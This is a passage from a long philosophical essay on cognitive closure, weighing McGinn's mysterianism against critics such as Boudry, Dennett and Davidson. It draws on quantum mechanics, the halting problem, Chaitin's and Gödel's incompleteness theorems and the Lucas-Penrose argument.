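Dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, is an example of a false theory that makes sense to people. If McGinn is right, dualists feel they understand consciousness while the real explanation is out of their reach. According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn recognises this situation but overlooks its opposite, in which people have a true theory but can't make sense of it.

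Boudry and colleagues discuss a milder example from geometry. Hardly anyone can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but it is still easy to work out facts about it, such as how many edges it has. If you slide a square at right angles to itself, it sweeps out a cube. The cube has 4 edges from the square's starting position, 4 from its final position, and 4 traced by its corners, which makes 12. If you could slide the cube in a fourth direction, you would get 12 edges at the start, 12 at the end, and 8 traced by the corners, so a tesseract has 32 edges.

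McGinn writes that it is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" how consciousness arises from matter, and that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". These remarks describe how it feels to think about the problem, and people have felt much the same about theories that turned out to be true. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that the claims that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once defied common sense. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them and know they are equal. A correct theory of consciousness might likewise keep seeming wrong to the people who had established it.

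So the bewilderment supports at most the weaker kind of closure, in which we could never grasp the true theory. It may not support even that, because a badly put question could also bewilder people. Vlerick and Boudry compare asking how consciousness emerges from matter with asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body. If there are no such souls, nobody should expect an explanation of how one enters a body.

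Vlerick and Boudry are less fair when they suggest that McGinn has nothing else to offer. He also argues that neither introspection nor the study of brains could give us the concept of P, the property that is supposed to explain consciousness. This argument is about access to the concept, not about feeling puzzled. Vlerick's point about tools is a better answer to it. For the argument to work, McGinn would have to show that no future instrument, notation or method could help anyone form that concept.

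### Whether an ungrasped theory counts as understanding

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn’in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, defends McGinn. She denies that people grasp dualism or its rivals, because none of these theories has relieved the puzzlement about the mind. She also rejects Vlerick and Boudry's historical examples of people grasping a false theory while closed to the true one. Aristotle's followers grasped a false account of how the planets move, but they were not closed to the true one, since people later found it. She is right about the planets, but Vlerick and Boudry don't need those examples, because their case against McGinn depends on the possibility of having a true theory without grasping it.

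Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu mainly argues that having accurate sentences within reach is not understanding. A seven-year-old who has just learned to read could read Newton's physics aloud, and many people own science books they have never understood. If having the sentences were enough for access, the child would have access to Newton's physics. Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu holds that someone who understands a theory must also see how its statements support and explain one another. On her reading, McGinn's closure includes failing to grasp the true theory as well as failing to reach it, so his evidence of bewilderment supports his view after all.

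The example of the child shows that understanding a theory takes more than repeating it. Unlike the child, a physicist who finds quantum mechanics bizarre can use the theory. She can derive results from it, explain why an experiment came out as it did, and notice when a student has made a mistake. She may not feel that the theory makes sense, but Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu gives no reason to think that someone who can use a theory needs that feeling. If McGinn accepted Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu's reading, his claim would also become much weaker, because it would allow scientists to find the correct theory of consciousness, test it and apply it, provided they went on finding it strange.

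### Quantum mechanics as a test

In the double-slit experiment, physicists send electrons one at a time towards a barrier with two slits and record where each lands on a screen beyond it. To predict the pattern, they assign a number called an amplitude to each route an electron could take to a point on the screen, add the amplitudes, and square the size of the sum to get the probability of it landing there.

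Suppose each route has an amplitude of 0.1 at a certain spot. With only one slit open, the probability that an electron lands there is 0.1², or 0.01. With both open it is 0.2², or 0.04, which is four times as much instead of twice as much. At another spot, the amplitudes might be 0.1 and −0.1. Either slit alone would again give 0.01, but with both open the amplitudes cancel and no electrons land there at all. (In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, which makes them harder still to picture.)

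The arithmetic of quantum interference is easy and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nothing in everyday life prepares us for an object that stops reaching a place when a second path to it opens. The physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues ask whether McGinn and Chomsky would call humans closed to the quantum world. If they say yes, closure is compatible with a highly successful science, and a science of consciousness could succeed in the same way. If they say no, our bewilderment about consciousness is very weak evidence of closure.

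This is a strong challenge, but quantum mechanics is not a perfect example of access without grasp. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the positions of the planets quite well, and Vlerick and Boudry rightly deny that it gave anyone access to how the solar system works. Good predictions therefore don't prove that physicists have a true theory of what electrons are doing. Boudry and colleagues themselves point out that physicists can describe the same quantum state in several mathematical ways. One replaces amplitudes with quantities like ordinary probabilities, except that they can be negative. All these descriptions give the same predictions, and physicists don't try to agree on which is the true picture. McGinn could say that we have an excellent method of calculation and are closed to the reality behind it. He would then have to explain how people closed to that reality could find out so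 much about how it behaves.

Boudry's article in The Conversation cites the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* whose answer to the ultimate question of life is 42. Nobody knows what this means. If scientists had an equally opaque formula for consciousness, McGinn could fairly say that the mystery remained. Quantum mechanics, by contrast, connects with the rest of physics and explains a great deal, including why atoms are stable.

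Quantum mechanics also becomes less strange with practice. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, while experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they have calculated the right one. They develop this intuition partly through analogies. The uncertainty principle, for example, limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, but a similar limit holds for all waves. A sound that lasts only an instant can't have a definite pitch, because pitch depends on a wave repeating over time. One analogy can also support another. Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom drew on the solar system, which had itself once seemed absurd, and Newton had made orbits easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Boudry and colleagues claim only that people's grasp of quantum mechanics can keep improving, not that anyone will ever find it completely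 intuitive. Such improvement is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what humans can imagine.

### Closure as a law of biology

According to a summary on Kuhn's website that McGinn verified in June 2026, he still thinks humans can never understand the link between mind and brain. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he goes further and proposes a "law of biological closure", that every organism is built to know some things and not others. He lists many kinds of closure, including the limits of sight, attention, memory and logic. For example, we have no eyes in the backs of our heads, and we lose track of sentences that are too long.

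Most of these limits apply only to the unaided mind. A driver uses a mirror to see behind her, and a reader can take a long sentence apart on paper. McGinn also includes our ignorance of much of the past, but if an event left no traces, our ignorance of it isn't due to a limit of the mind. The law may well be true if it means only that every animal has mental strengths and weaknesses. But closure in McGinn's original sense is a much stronger claim, and he can't establish it by listing weaknesses, since people have found ways around most of them.

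A few items on his list are harder to dismiss. We can't tell someone who has never felt pain what it is like, and philosophers have tried for over two thousand years to agree on a definition of knowledge without success. No instrument yet helps with either problem. These are reasons to take closure seriously in particular cases, but they are not instances of a law that applies to all living things.

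### A wall or a swamp

Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow down than to stop altogether, though people who believe in closure often write as if it would one day stop. On the slowdown view, each step takes more effort than the last, but no step is impossible. Boudry and colleagues quote Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next one harder.

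Suppose the first discovery in some field takes one unit of effort and each later one takes twice as much as the one before. Ten discoveries would take 1,023 units, twenty about a million, and thirty about 1.07 billion. Enough further effort would always bring another discovery. But a civilisation that only ever has a billion units would never make the thirtieth, because it would run out of resources, even though it was not cognitively closed to it.

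Slow progress doesn't rule out a real limit either. A science might advance forever without passing a certain point, like the mind in Walsh's example, whose improvements keep halving. McGinn's claim also concerns particular problems, not science as a whole. Neuroscientists could keep finding more detailed connections between brain activity and experience for centuries, at growing expense, without getting any closer to P. To them it would feel like a swamp, even if McGinn were right. Boudry and colleagues give good reasons to expect science as a whole to slow down gradually, but we can't tell from this whether we could answer any particular question.

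### Ruling out every possible aid

Vlerick concludes that closure is possible but does not follow from the fact that biology constrains our thinking. To show that humans are closed to something, one would have to show that no combination of tools, methods and collaborators, including tools nobody has invented yet, could ever give them access to it. Aristotle could not have foreseen the mathematics and instruments that led to relativity, and we are probably no better at foreseeing what people will use in two thousand years.

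Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn's position is close to a paradox. To know that consciousness is beyond us, he would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works, and why the two don't match. On his own view, he can't know enough about consciousness to say this. I don't think that is quite right, because people can sometimes recognise a limit without knowing what lies beyond it. A colour-blind man can find out that other people see a difference he doesn't, even though he doesn't know what it looks like. But he learns this from people who can see it, and McGinn has no one who understands consciousness to learn from.

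Mathematicians have met a similarly demanding standard of proof. For two thousand years, people tried to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that this is impossible. He didn't have to try every construction, because he could describe exactly what the two tools can do and show that they can't divide some angles, such as one of 60 degrees. Yet Archimedes had known how to do it for any angle with a ruler that had two marks on it. Nobody can describe the human mind as exactly as Wantzel described his tools, let alone list everything people might one day add to it.

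## Whether we can make sense of a truth we could never think

Nobody can give an example of a truth that no human could think, because stating it would mean thinking it. But the idea isn't contradictory. There are whole numbers that nobody will ever write out in digits, even though nobody can write one out as an example. We can also point to truths that other creatures can't think. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, mentions the honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that Greece has an economic crisis. A more intelligent being might be able to list facts that we can't think in the same way.

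Some philosophers reply that humans have language, so the bee is a poor guide to our own case. Others doubt that the phrase "a truth no human could think" describes anything, in which case there is nothing to find evidence of.

### Whether anyone who can ask can understand the answer

Dennett's objection that animals can't even ask the questions whose answers escape them also appears in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, which Işıkgil (2016) quotes in *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism*. Dennett asked for a clear case of an animal or a person who is baffled by a question and would still be baffled after hearing the true answer. He thought that until McGinn produced one, comparisons with animals were no evidence of closure in humans.

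Dennett also imagined a library that contains every possible book. One of them must be the best explanation of consciousness that anyone could write in under 500 pages of short English sentences. He asked why we couldn't understand the book if we can understand every sentence in it. But even the best such book might not explain consciousness well. The library also contains the best account of relativity in words that a three-year-old knows, and a three-year-old who understood every sentence of it might still learn very little about relativity.

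The philosopher Uriah Kriegel went further in 2003, arguing that understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. Nobody understands "Does John love Mary?" without understanding both "John loves Mary" and "John does not love Mary", and one of these is the answer. Kriegel accepts that humans may be permanently ignorant of some things, but he denies that a lack of concepts could be the reason.

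His example works because a yes-or-no question, unlike other questions, already contains the words of its answer. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, rejects Kriegel's argument. Işıkgil reports one of his counterexamples, in which someone who can count only to ten may understand "What is John's weight?" without understanding the answer "150 pounds". In general, you need the concept of an F to ask what an F is, but to understand the answer "an F is a G" you also need the concept of a G. People could likewise ask how heredity works before anyone had the concept of DNA. In both examples people could have learned the concepts they lacked, so neither is a case of closure. But the examples do refute Kriegel's claim about questions in general, and he would need another reason to think people can always acquire the concepts an answer requires.

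Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, also defends the comparison with animals. A dog can't think that it is Tuesday, presumably because it has no language. A colour-blind animal can't detect redness, but not because it lacks language, since animals with colour vision see red without being able to ask about it. Demircioğlu calls the first case linguistic closure and the second non-linguistic closure. He argues that humans might be subject to non-linguistic closure even though we can ask questions, because it doesn't depend on whether a creature can ask them. He doesn't claim to have shown that we are. He compares his argument to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the earth, they get light from the sun and have moons.

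The colour-blind animal makes human closure worth taking seriously, but Dennett could still answer that language makes up for what our senses lack, as it does for the colour-blind man whose wife tells him which things are red. We can't learn whether language would still leave some gaps by studying animals that don't have it.

Demircioğlu grants that people can ask about any property, because asking requires little knowledge of it. Someone who knows no physics can ask about space-time by calling it "that property that physicists call 'space-time'". McGinn (2021) makes a similar point about belief in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*. You can believe on general grounds that the tallest man in the world is over eight feet tall without knowing anything about the man himself. In the same way, we can talk about P as whatever property of the brain explains consciousness without knowing what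 P is. So our ability to ask about P is weak evidence that we could understand the answer. The same approach suggests how we might talk about unthinkable truths in general, by describing them from outside as truths that no human could think.

### A language that nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that such a description is empty, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He attacked the idea that peoples might have systems of concepts, or "conceptual schemes", so different that a truth in one has no counterpart in another. He assumed that speakers share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language that contained many truths but we could not translate at all.

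Davidson asked how we could ever recognise a language we could never translate. To tell that a creature's sounds are speech, we have to work out what some of them mean. We do this by matching the sounds to what is happening around the creature, and by assuming that it believes mostly what we would believe in its place. If it always makes one sound when it rains and another when food arrives, we can begin to guess what those sounds mean. If we could never match any sound to anything, that would be as good evidence that the creature wasn't speaking as that it spoke a language we couldn't translate.

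Davidson argued that we would have no idea what it meant to call the sentences of an untranslatable language true. This was his answer to the objection that the creature could still be saying true things, whether or not we could tell. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a language using sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The first half names a German sentence, and the second half translates it into English. Davidson thought this was our best account of what truth is, and it depends on translation.

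Neither part of the argument rules out an untranslatable language. The first concerns whether we could recognise one, and a language could exist without our recognising it. The second assumes that we understand truth only where we can translate. But a traveller who finds an inscription in an unknown script can wonder whether it is true without assuming that anyone could translate it. Davidson's argument is stronger as a warning about evidence. If we shared nothing with another mind, its behaviour could not give us good reason to believe that it knew truths we couldn't think.

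Davidson also considered a case in which we can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians can translate the language of Pluto, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. This seems to give us second-hand evidence of an untranslatable language. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. The answer depends on how much else we could check. If the Saturnians told us that a Plutonian had predicted a comet, and the comet appeared, we would have some reason to trust their other translations.

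### People who never pass the mental age of nine

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that some people never develop beyond a mental age of nine, and assumed that they could never understand relativity or Gödel's theorem, a result in logic. He then imagined a whole species of such people, with a language that we could translate into part of ours. If nobody else existed and a philosopher among them suggested that there were truths none of them could ever conceive, the suggestion would make sense and be right. Another philosopher who called it meaningless because they had no way to express such truths would be wrong. Nagel thought that we are probably in the same position as these people.

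Nagel's argument shows that the idea of a truth we could never think makes sense. We know what the first philosopher's guess means, because we can see what makes it true. To make the guess, he needs only general concepts, such as "there are" and "truth", and the idea of a mind with limits, not the concept of curved space-time. Since we have those general concepts too, we can make the same guess about ourselves. The argument gives us much less reason to think that our guess is true.

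These people also differ from Davidson's completely alien speakers. If one of them met us, he could translate most of what we said about food, weather and family, and would fail to understand only some of our language. Davidson had an argument about partial failures too. If your friend sees a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and remarks on the handsome yawl, which is another type, he may have mistaken one boat for the other, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. You can often interpret such a remark either way, by assuming he means what you would mean and is wrong, or by assuming he is right and uses the word differently. Davidson concluded that even when translation partly fails, we can't clearly tell whether someone has different concepts or only different opinions.

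This is a real difficulty when two speakers disagree about boats, but it is less serious for Nagel's people. Suppose one of them hears an astronomer talk in words he can't translate and then say, in words he can, that the sun will go dark on Tuesday at noon. If she repeatedly makes such predictions and they come true, he has good evidence that the untranslatable words help her find out truths. He can't say what the truths are, but he doesn't have to choose between calling her words false and calling them noise. Partial untranslatability therefore escapes Davidson's argument, because we can use the part we understand to check the rest.

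It is harder to say what would make the leftover part permanently untranslatable, since languages often borrow words they lack. Matti Eklund discusses a related problem in his book *Alien Structure* (2024), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A language might have no predicates and simply string names together. But if an English speaker can paraphrase "αβγ" as "α, β and γ stand in relation R to each other", it may be a familiar kind of language that only looks alien. We could suspect the same of any example we can explain.

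Hofweber proposes a stricter test. Suppose a visitor has mastered our language and knows some truth that we don't. The truth is beyond us in principle if the visitor could never communicate it to us, however hard it tried, but not if we only lacked a teacher. A visitor could easily pass on the name of a distant object, as our ancestors passed on the name of Socrates. It could also give us a new predicate, just as Nagel's people could learn to say "space-time", but Hofweber leaves open whether we would understand what we represented with it.

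### Whether human language can state every fact

Hofweber thinks that no visitor could pass this test. He develops the view in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), where he argues that human minds constrain which facts there are, though they don't create them. On his view, the things in the world are completely independent of us, so electrons would have existed even if people had not.

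Hofweber asks whether there are facts we couldn't state even with unlimited time and memory. This excludes truths that are merely too long for us. For example, there are about 10²⁴ grains of sand on earth, and nobody could live long enough to state the distance from every grain to every other. But we can state the distance between any two grains, so with unlimited time and memory we could state them all.

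Hofweber's argument that there are no truths we could never think depends on how we talk about facts. Many philosophers think that in the sentence "Ann said that it is raining", the words "that it is raining" refer to an object called a proposition, much as "Ann" refers to a person. On this view, propositions exist independently of us, and we may be able to express only some of them. Hofweber suggests instead that the words "that it is raining" specify what Ann said without referring to any object.

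Hofweber then looks at words like "something" and "everything". If a girl wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. So "something" can't be picking out an object here. He thinks it is shorthand for a very long list joined by "or". She wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, or she wants a sandwich, and so on through every way of completing "she wants" in our language. In the same way, "everything" can be shorthand for a list joined by "and".

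Hofweber argues that if facts aren't objects, "every fact" must work like this second list. The claim that every fact can be stated then means that it is possible to state that snow is white, and to state that grass is green, and so on through all the sentences of our language. Each item is true because we can state anything that one of our sentences states, so the whole claim is true.

Our language seems to have too few sentences to state every fact. We can number all the finite strings of words as first, second, third and so on, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers can't all be numbered this way, and there is a separate fact about each of them. Hofweber answers that a sentence such as "it is a real number" can state different facts when "it" stands for different numbers. He therefore counts a fact as one we can state if access to some object is all we would need to state it, and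 he revises his long list to include such sentences.

The obvious objection is that Hofweber's conclusion relies on a verbal trick, like that of a woman who says she owns everything but means by "everything" only her own things. Hofweber discusses this example and says that his case is different. The woman leaves out things that exist but aren't hers, whereas he leaves nothing out, because on his view there is no larger collection of facts from which ours have been selected. If an alien's inscription couldn't be translated into our language, even in principle, he would say that it has no content at all.

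Nagel's people create a more serious problem for Hofweber's argument, because one of their philosophers could use it too. "Everything" in her language would be shorthand for a list of her sentences, so she would conclude that her people could state every fact and, as Hofweber does about us, that nobody could represent more facts than they can. But we can represent more, so her conclusion is false. We therefore can't trust the same argument when we use it to conclude that no visitors could represent more facts than we can.

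Hofweber might answer that these people could learn relativity after all, given unlimited time and memory and a good enough teacher. But this is close to Deutsch's view of human learning, and studying the grammar of "everything" can't establish it. Eklund (2025), reviewing the book, notes that its case for idealism rests mainly on a linguistic argument, and that Hofweber spends much of the book defending that way of arguing. Hofweber himself considers it an open question in the study of language whether phrases like "that it is raining" refer to objects. If they do, he thinks we should expect some facts to be beyond us.

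### Truths that are easy to think and impossible to know

Some truths are unknowable for a reason that has nothing to do with being hard to think. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. Suppose that some truth, *p*, is never known by anybody. Then the following sentence is also true:

*p* is true, and nobody ever knows that *p* is true.

Suppose somebody knew this sentence. She would then know both halves. Since she knew the first half, somebody would know that *p* is true. But nobody can know something false, so the second half would also be true, and nobody would know that *p* is true. This is a contradiction, so nobody can know the sentence.

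Hofweber gives an example that will do for *p*. On 18 February 1923 the number of grains of sand on earth was either odd or even, and presumably nobody will ever know which. One of these two sentences is therefore true:

- The number was odd, and nobody ever knows that it was odd.
- The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was even.

Nobody could know which of the two sentences is true, but both are easy to understand, and someone could even guess the right one. So being unable to know something is different from being unable to think it.

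Fitch's argument refutes anyone who claims that every truth is knowable but admits that some truths are never known. It relies on sentences such as "It rained that day, and nobody ever knows that it did", which can be true but cannot be known to be true. The argument does not refute Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever can be understood, because anyone who speaks English can understand these sentences. It doesn't support McGinn's view either. If "nobody" covers every mind, even a mind far above ours could not know such a sentence to be true, because of what the sentence says about knowledge.

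Hofweber discusses a related case about thought itself. Suppose there is a pebble that nobody ever thinks about. If you thought that nobody ever thinks about this pebble, you would be thinking about it, so your thought would be false. But you could still have the thought, so even this is not an example of something that humans can't think.

### What success and failure can show

Whether we would find signs of unthinkable truths depends on how they are connected with the truths we can think. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, calls one possibility the "sub-algebra hypothesis". Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so someone who used only these operations would never arrive at a half. In an article for Oxford University Press's blog, he suggests that the facts we can represent might be closed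 off in a similar way, so that we could also represent the cause of any event and the explanation of any fact that we could represent. Scientists who looked for causes and explanations would then never come across an unthinkable fact, however many there were.

McGinn's view about consciousness conflicts with the sub-algebra hypothesis. He thinks we can represent the fact that brains produce experience but not the explanation of it, much as someone who has only whole numbers can ask what 1 divided by 2 is but can't represent the answer. If he is right, we should expect to keep failing to answer certain questions. Under the sub-algebra hypothesis, however, unthinkable facts could exist without ordinary science ever running into them, so its failure to do so is no evidence against them.

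When we keep failing to answer a question, it is still hard to know what to conclude. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never find out what the stars are made of. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying chemical elements in the sun by studying its light. That one success proved Comte wrong, but another twenty-five years without one would not have shown that the question was unanswerable, because someone could still have answered it later.

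Failure to solve a problem can be evidence, though not proof, that it is closed to us. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a problem is closed to us. If it had a 90 per cent chance of being solved by now if we were capable of solving it, our failure should raise your estimate to about 91 per cent. If that chance was only 10 per cent, your estimate should rise only to about 53 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer for consciousness, because nobody knows how long a science of it should take.

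Solving a problem can refute a supposed limit on human thought, but failing to solve one can't confirm a limit. The list of refuted limits therefore grows over the centuries, while no limits are confirmed. This would happen even if we could never solve some of the problems that remain open.

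## What logic and physics forbid to every material mind

A proof can show that a problem has no solution, which a long record of failure can't. Wantzel, for example, proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can trisect every angle. Mathematicians have also proved that computers can't solve several kinds of problem. If Deutsch is right that a computer could imitate any physical object, these results apply to every material mind. Physicists have added limits on how much information a piece of matter can store and how fast it can compute. Either sort of limit would put humans below another mind only if that mind could escape it.

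### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish and others run forever. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will continue past 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5). Mathematicians have suspected since 1742 that it will never stop, but none has proved it. Watching the program can't prove it either, because a program that has run for a billion years may still stop later.

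If one program could work out whether any other program would ever stop, it would settle this question and many more. It follows from Turing's work of 1936 that nobody can write such a program. Suppose somebody has, and call it Checker. Given the text of any program and an input, Checker always prints the right answer, either "stops" or "runs forever". It would then be easy to write a second program, Contrary, that works as follows:

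1. Contrary takes the text of some program as its input.
2. It runs Checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. If Checker prints "stops", Contrary goes round in a loop forever. If Checker prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Checker prints "stops" and stops if Checker prints "runs forever". Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

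The proof limits what a mind can find out, not what it can think, since anyone who knows what a program is can understand the question of whether a given one stops. It rules out only a single method that works for every program, and doesn't identify any program whose behaviour nobody could ever discover. Extra speed or memory wouldn't provide such a method, and if a computer could imitate people, they don't have one either. For any thinker that a computer can imitate, even one that makes mistakes, there is some program about which the thinker gives a wrong answer or none.

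A thinker who is willing to change her mind can end up with the right answer about whether any given program will stop. She guesses that it will run forever, starts it, and changes her answer if it stops. But if the program does run forever, she will never be certain of it. Her method resembles the guessing and correcting that Deutsch takes from Popper, so the proof threatens his view less than it may seem to. The method still fails for some harder questions, such as whether a program would stop on every possible input.

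### Truths that a theory cannot prove

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* summarises two theorems about such theories that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. According to the first, any consistent formal theory that includes a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. According to the second, no such theory can prove its own consistency.

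The argument about Checker helps to explain the first theorem. Suppose a theory proved nothing false and could settle, for every program, whether it stops. A computer could then go through all the theory's proofs, starting with the shortest, until it found one showing whether a given program stops. It could do this for any program, which is what Checker was supposed to do and is impossible. So for every theory that proves only truths, there is some program for which the theory can't settle this. That program must run forever, because if it stopped, we could prove that it did by running it.

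A stronger theory may settle what a weaker one leaves open. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, a stronger theory, can prove it. Second-order arithmetic can't prove its own consistency either, but third-order arithmetic can, and so on without end. The astrophysicist Luminet (2008), in *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*, therefore calls incompleteness "a moving limit". Incompleteness also doesn't affect every subject. Koellner mentions that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, which settles every question that one can state in its language.

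The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found a version of incompleteness that concerns complexity. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million 0s in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to specify them than to list them. According to Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, the result is roughly that every formal theory of arithmetic has a number *c* such that the theory cannot prove, of any particular string, that its complexity is greater than *c*.

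To see why, suppose a theory proved that a certain string had a complexity of more than a million bits, meaning that no program of a million bits or fewer could print it. We could write a program that searched through the theory's proofs until it found one like this, and then printed the string in that proof. The axioms and search instructions might take up only 10,000 bits. Running this program would refute the proof, so a consistent theory can't contain one.

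Yet we can be almost sure that particular strings are this complex. If you toss a coin 1,000,010 times and write down the results as 0s and 1s, there are 2^1,000,010 possible strings. There are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so fewer than one string in 512 has a program that short. You can therefore be more than 99.8 per cent sure that your string has a complexity of over a million bits, even though you could never prove it from the theory. Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved, but it doesn't stop anyone from thinking such a truth or having good reason to believe it.

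Raatikainen argues from counterexamples that *c* does not measure how powerful a theory is, although many people have interpreted the theorem that way. If it did, we might try to rank minds by the value of *c* for the theories they use.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in 1951, Gödel considered what his theorems imply about the human mind. He was thinking of an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and proves only truths. Suppose some formal theory proves exactly what this mathematician could prove. The theory is consistent, because it proves only truths, so there is a mathematical truth that it can't prove. The mathematician can't prove it either. It follows that at least one of these statements is true:

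- No machine could prove exactly what the human mind can prove.
- There are mathematical truths that no human could ever prove.

Gödel called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact". Koellner shows that it follows from a precise set of axioms about truth and about what humans can prove in principle. Gödel believed the first statement and rejected the second, but admitted that he couldn't prove this. According to *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), experts agree that at least one of the two must be true, but nobody has compelling evidence for or against either one alone.

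Anyone who believes that the mind is material and that a computer could imitate any matter has to reject the first statement and accept the second. Deutsch therefore seems committed to mathematical truths that no human could prove. But such a truth might be easy to understand. For example, it might be that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, and people might come to suspect this after checking a trillion cases. They would have the concepts needed to understand the claim and lack only a proof, so this is not closure in McGinn's sense.

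The theorem implies that if minds are machines, none of them can be the highest at mathematics, because another could always prove more. Suppose we can prove exactly what follows from a certain theory, and a visitor's mind works from the same theory with one more axiom, that ours is consistent. The visitor can prove everything we can, as well as a truth that we can't. A third mind, with a further axiom, could prove a truth that the visitor can't. But the visitor could tell us its extra axiom, and we could understand it and believe it on the visitor's word, so the visitor's advantage is not a difference in kind.

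If the human mind is a machine, it can't completely understand how it works, and Gödel said people would mistake this inability for the mind's "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". If he was right, our impression that we can always understand more is poor evidence for Deutsch's view, since we would have that impression even if our minds were limited.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. Any machine that proves theorems of arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", which in effect states that the machine cannot prove that very sentence. If the machine proved it, the sentence would be false. So if the machine is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is true. Lucas claimed that a person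 can see that it is true, and can therefore do something the machine can't. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the new machine has its own Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose defended arguments of this kind in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate, and suggested that they take place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If he is right, a material mind may escape the limits on computers, and Deutsch is wrong about what computers can imitate.

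But the Gödel sentence is true only if the machine is consistent, and people can't always see whether it is. Koellner gives the example of adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers, to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. The resulting theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

Lucas also needs to know that we are consistent. If we are consistent machines, Gödel's second theorem implies that we can't prove our own consistency. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they give up once they notice them, and that a truly inconsistent machine could prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. But our beliefs might contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake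 in it until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose answered that only the truths mathematicians regard as "unassailable" count, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose was too vague about what this meant.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that our own program might be too complicated for us to work out its Gödel sentence. As Koellner explains, William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson later proved that the assumptions behind Lucas's argument and Penrose's early one are compatible with the mind being a machine, and even with its knowing that it is a machine. The assumptions rule out only its knowing *which* machine it is. Penrose's 1994 argument uses a more complicated notion of truth, and *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument.

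In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered a sentence that causes similar trouble for Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but that doesn't give them a higher kind of mind than Lucas. So a mind that can prove another mind's Gödel sentence isn't necessarily of a higher kind.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to real people, because they make mistakes and don't reason only by formal rules. He claims to show, without assuming that people are error-free or reason only formally, that either human thinking is not computation or people have a "blind spot" in their understanding of how they think. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) derives a version of Gödel's disjunction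 for humanity as a whole, assuming only that human knowledge converges on the truth. If humans have such a blind spot, another mind might understand what we miss about ourselves but have a blind spot of its own.

### Answers that would take too long

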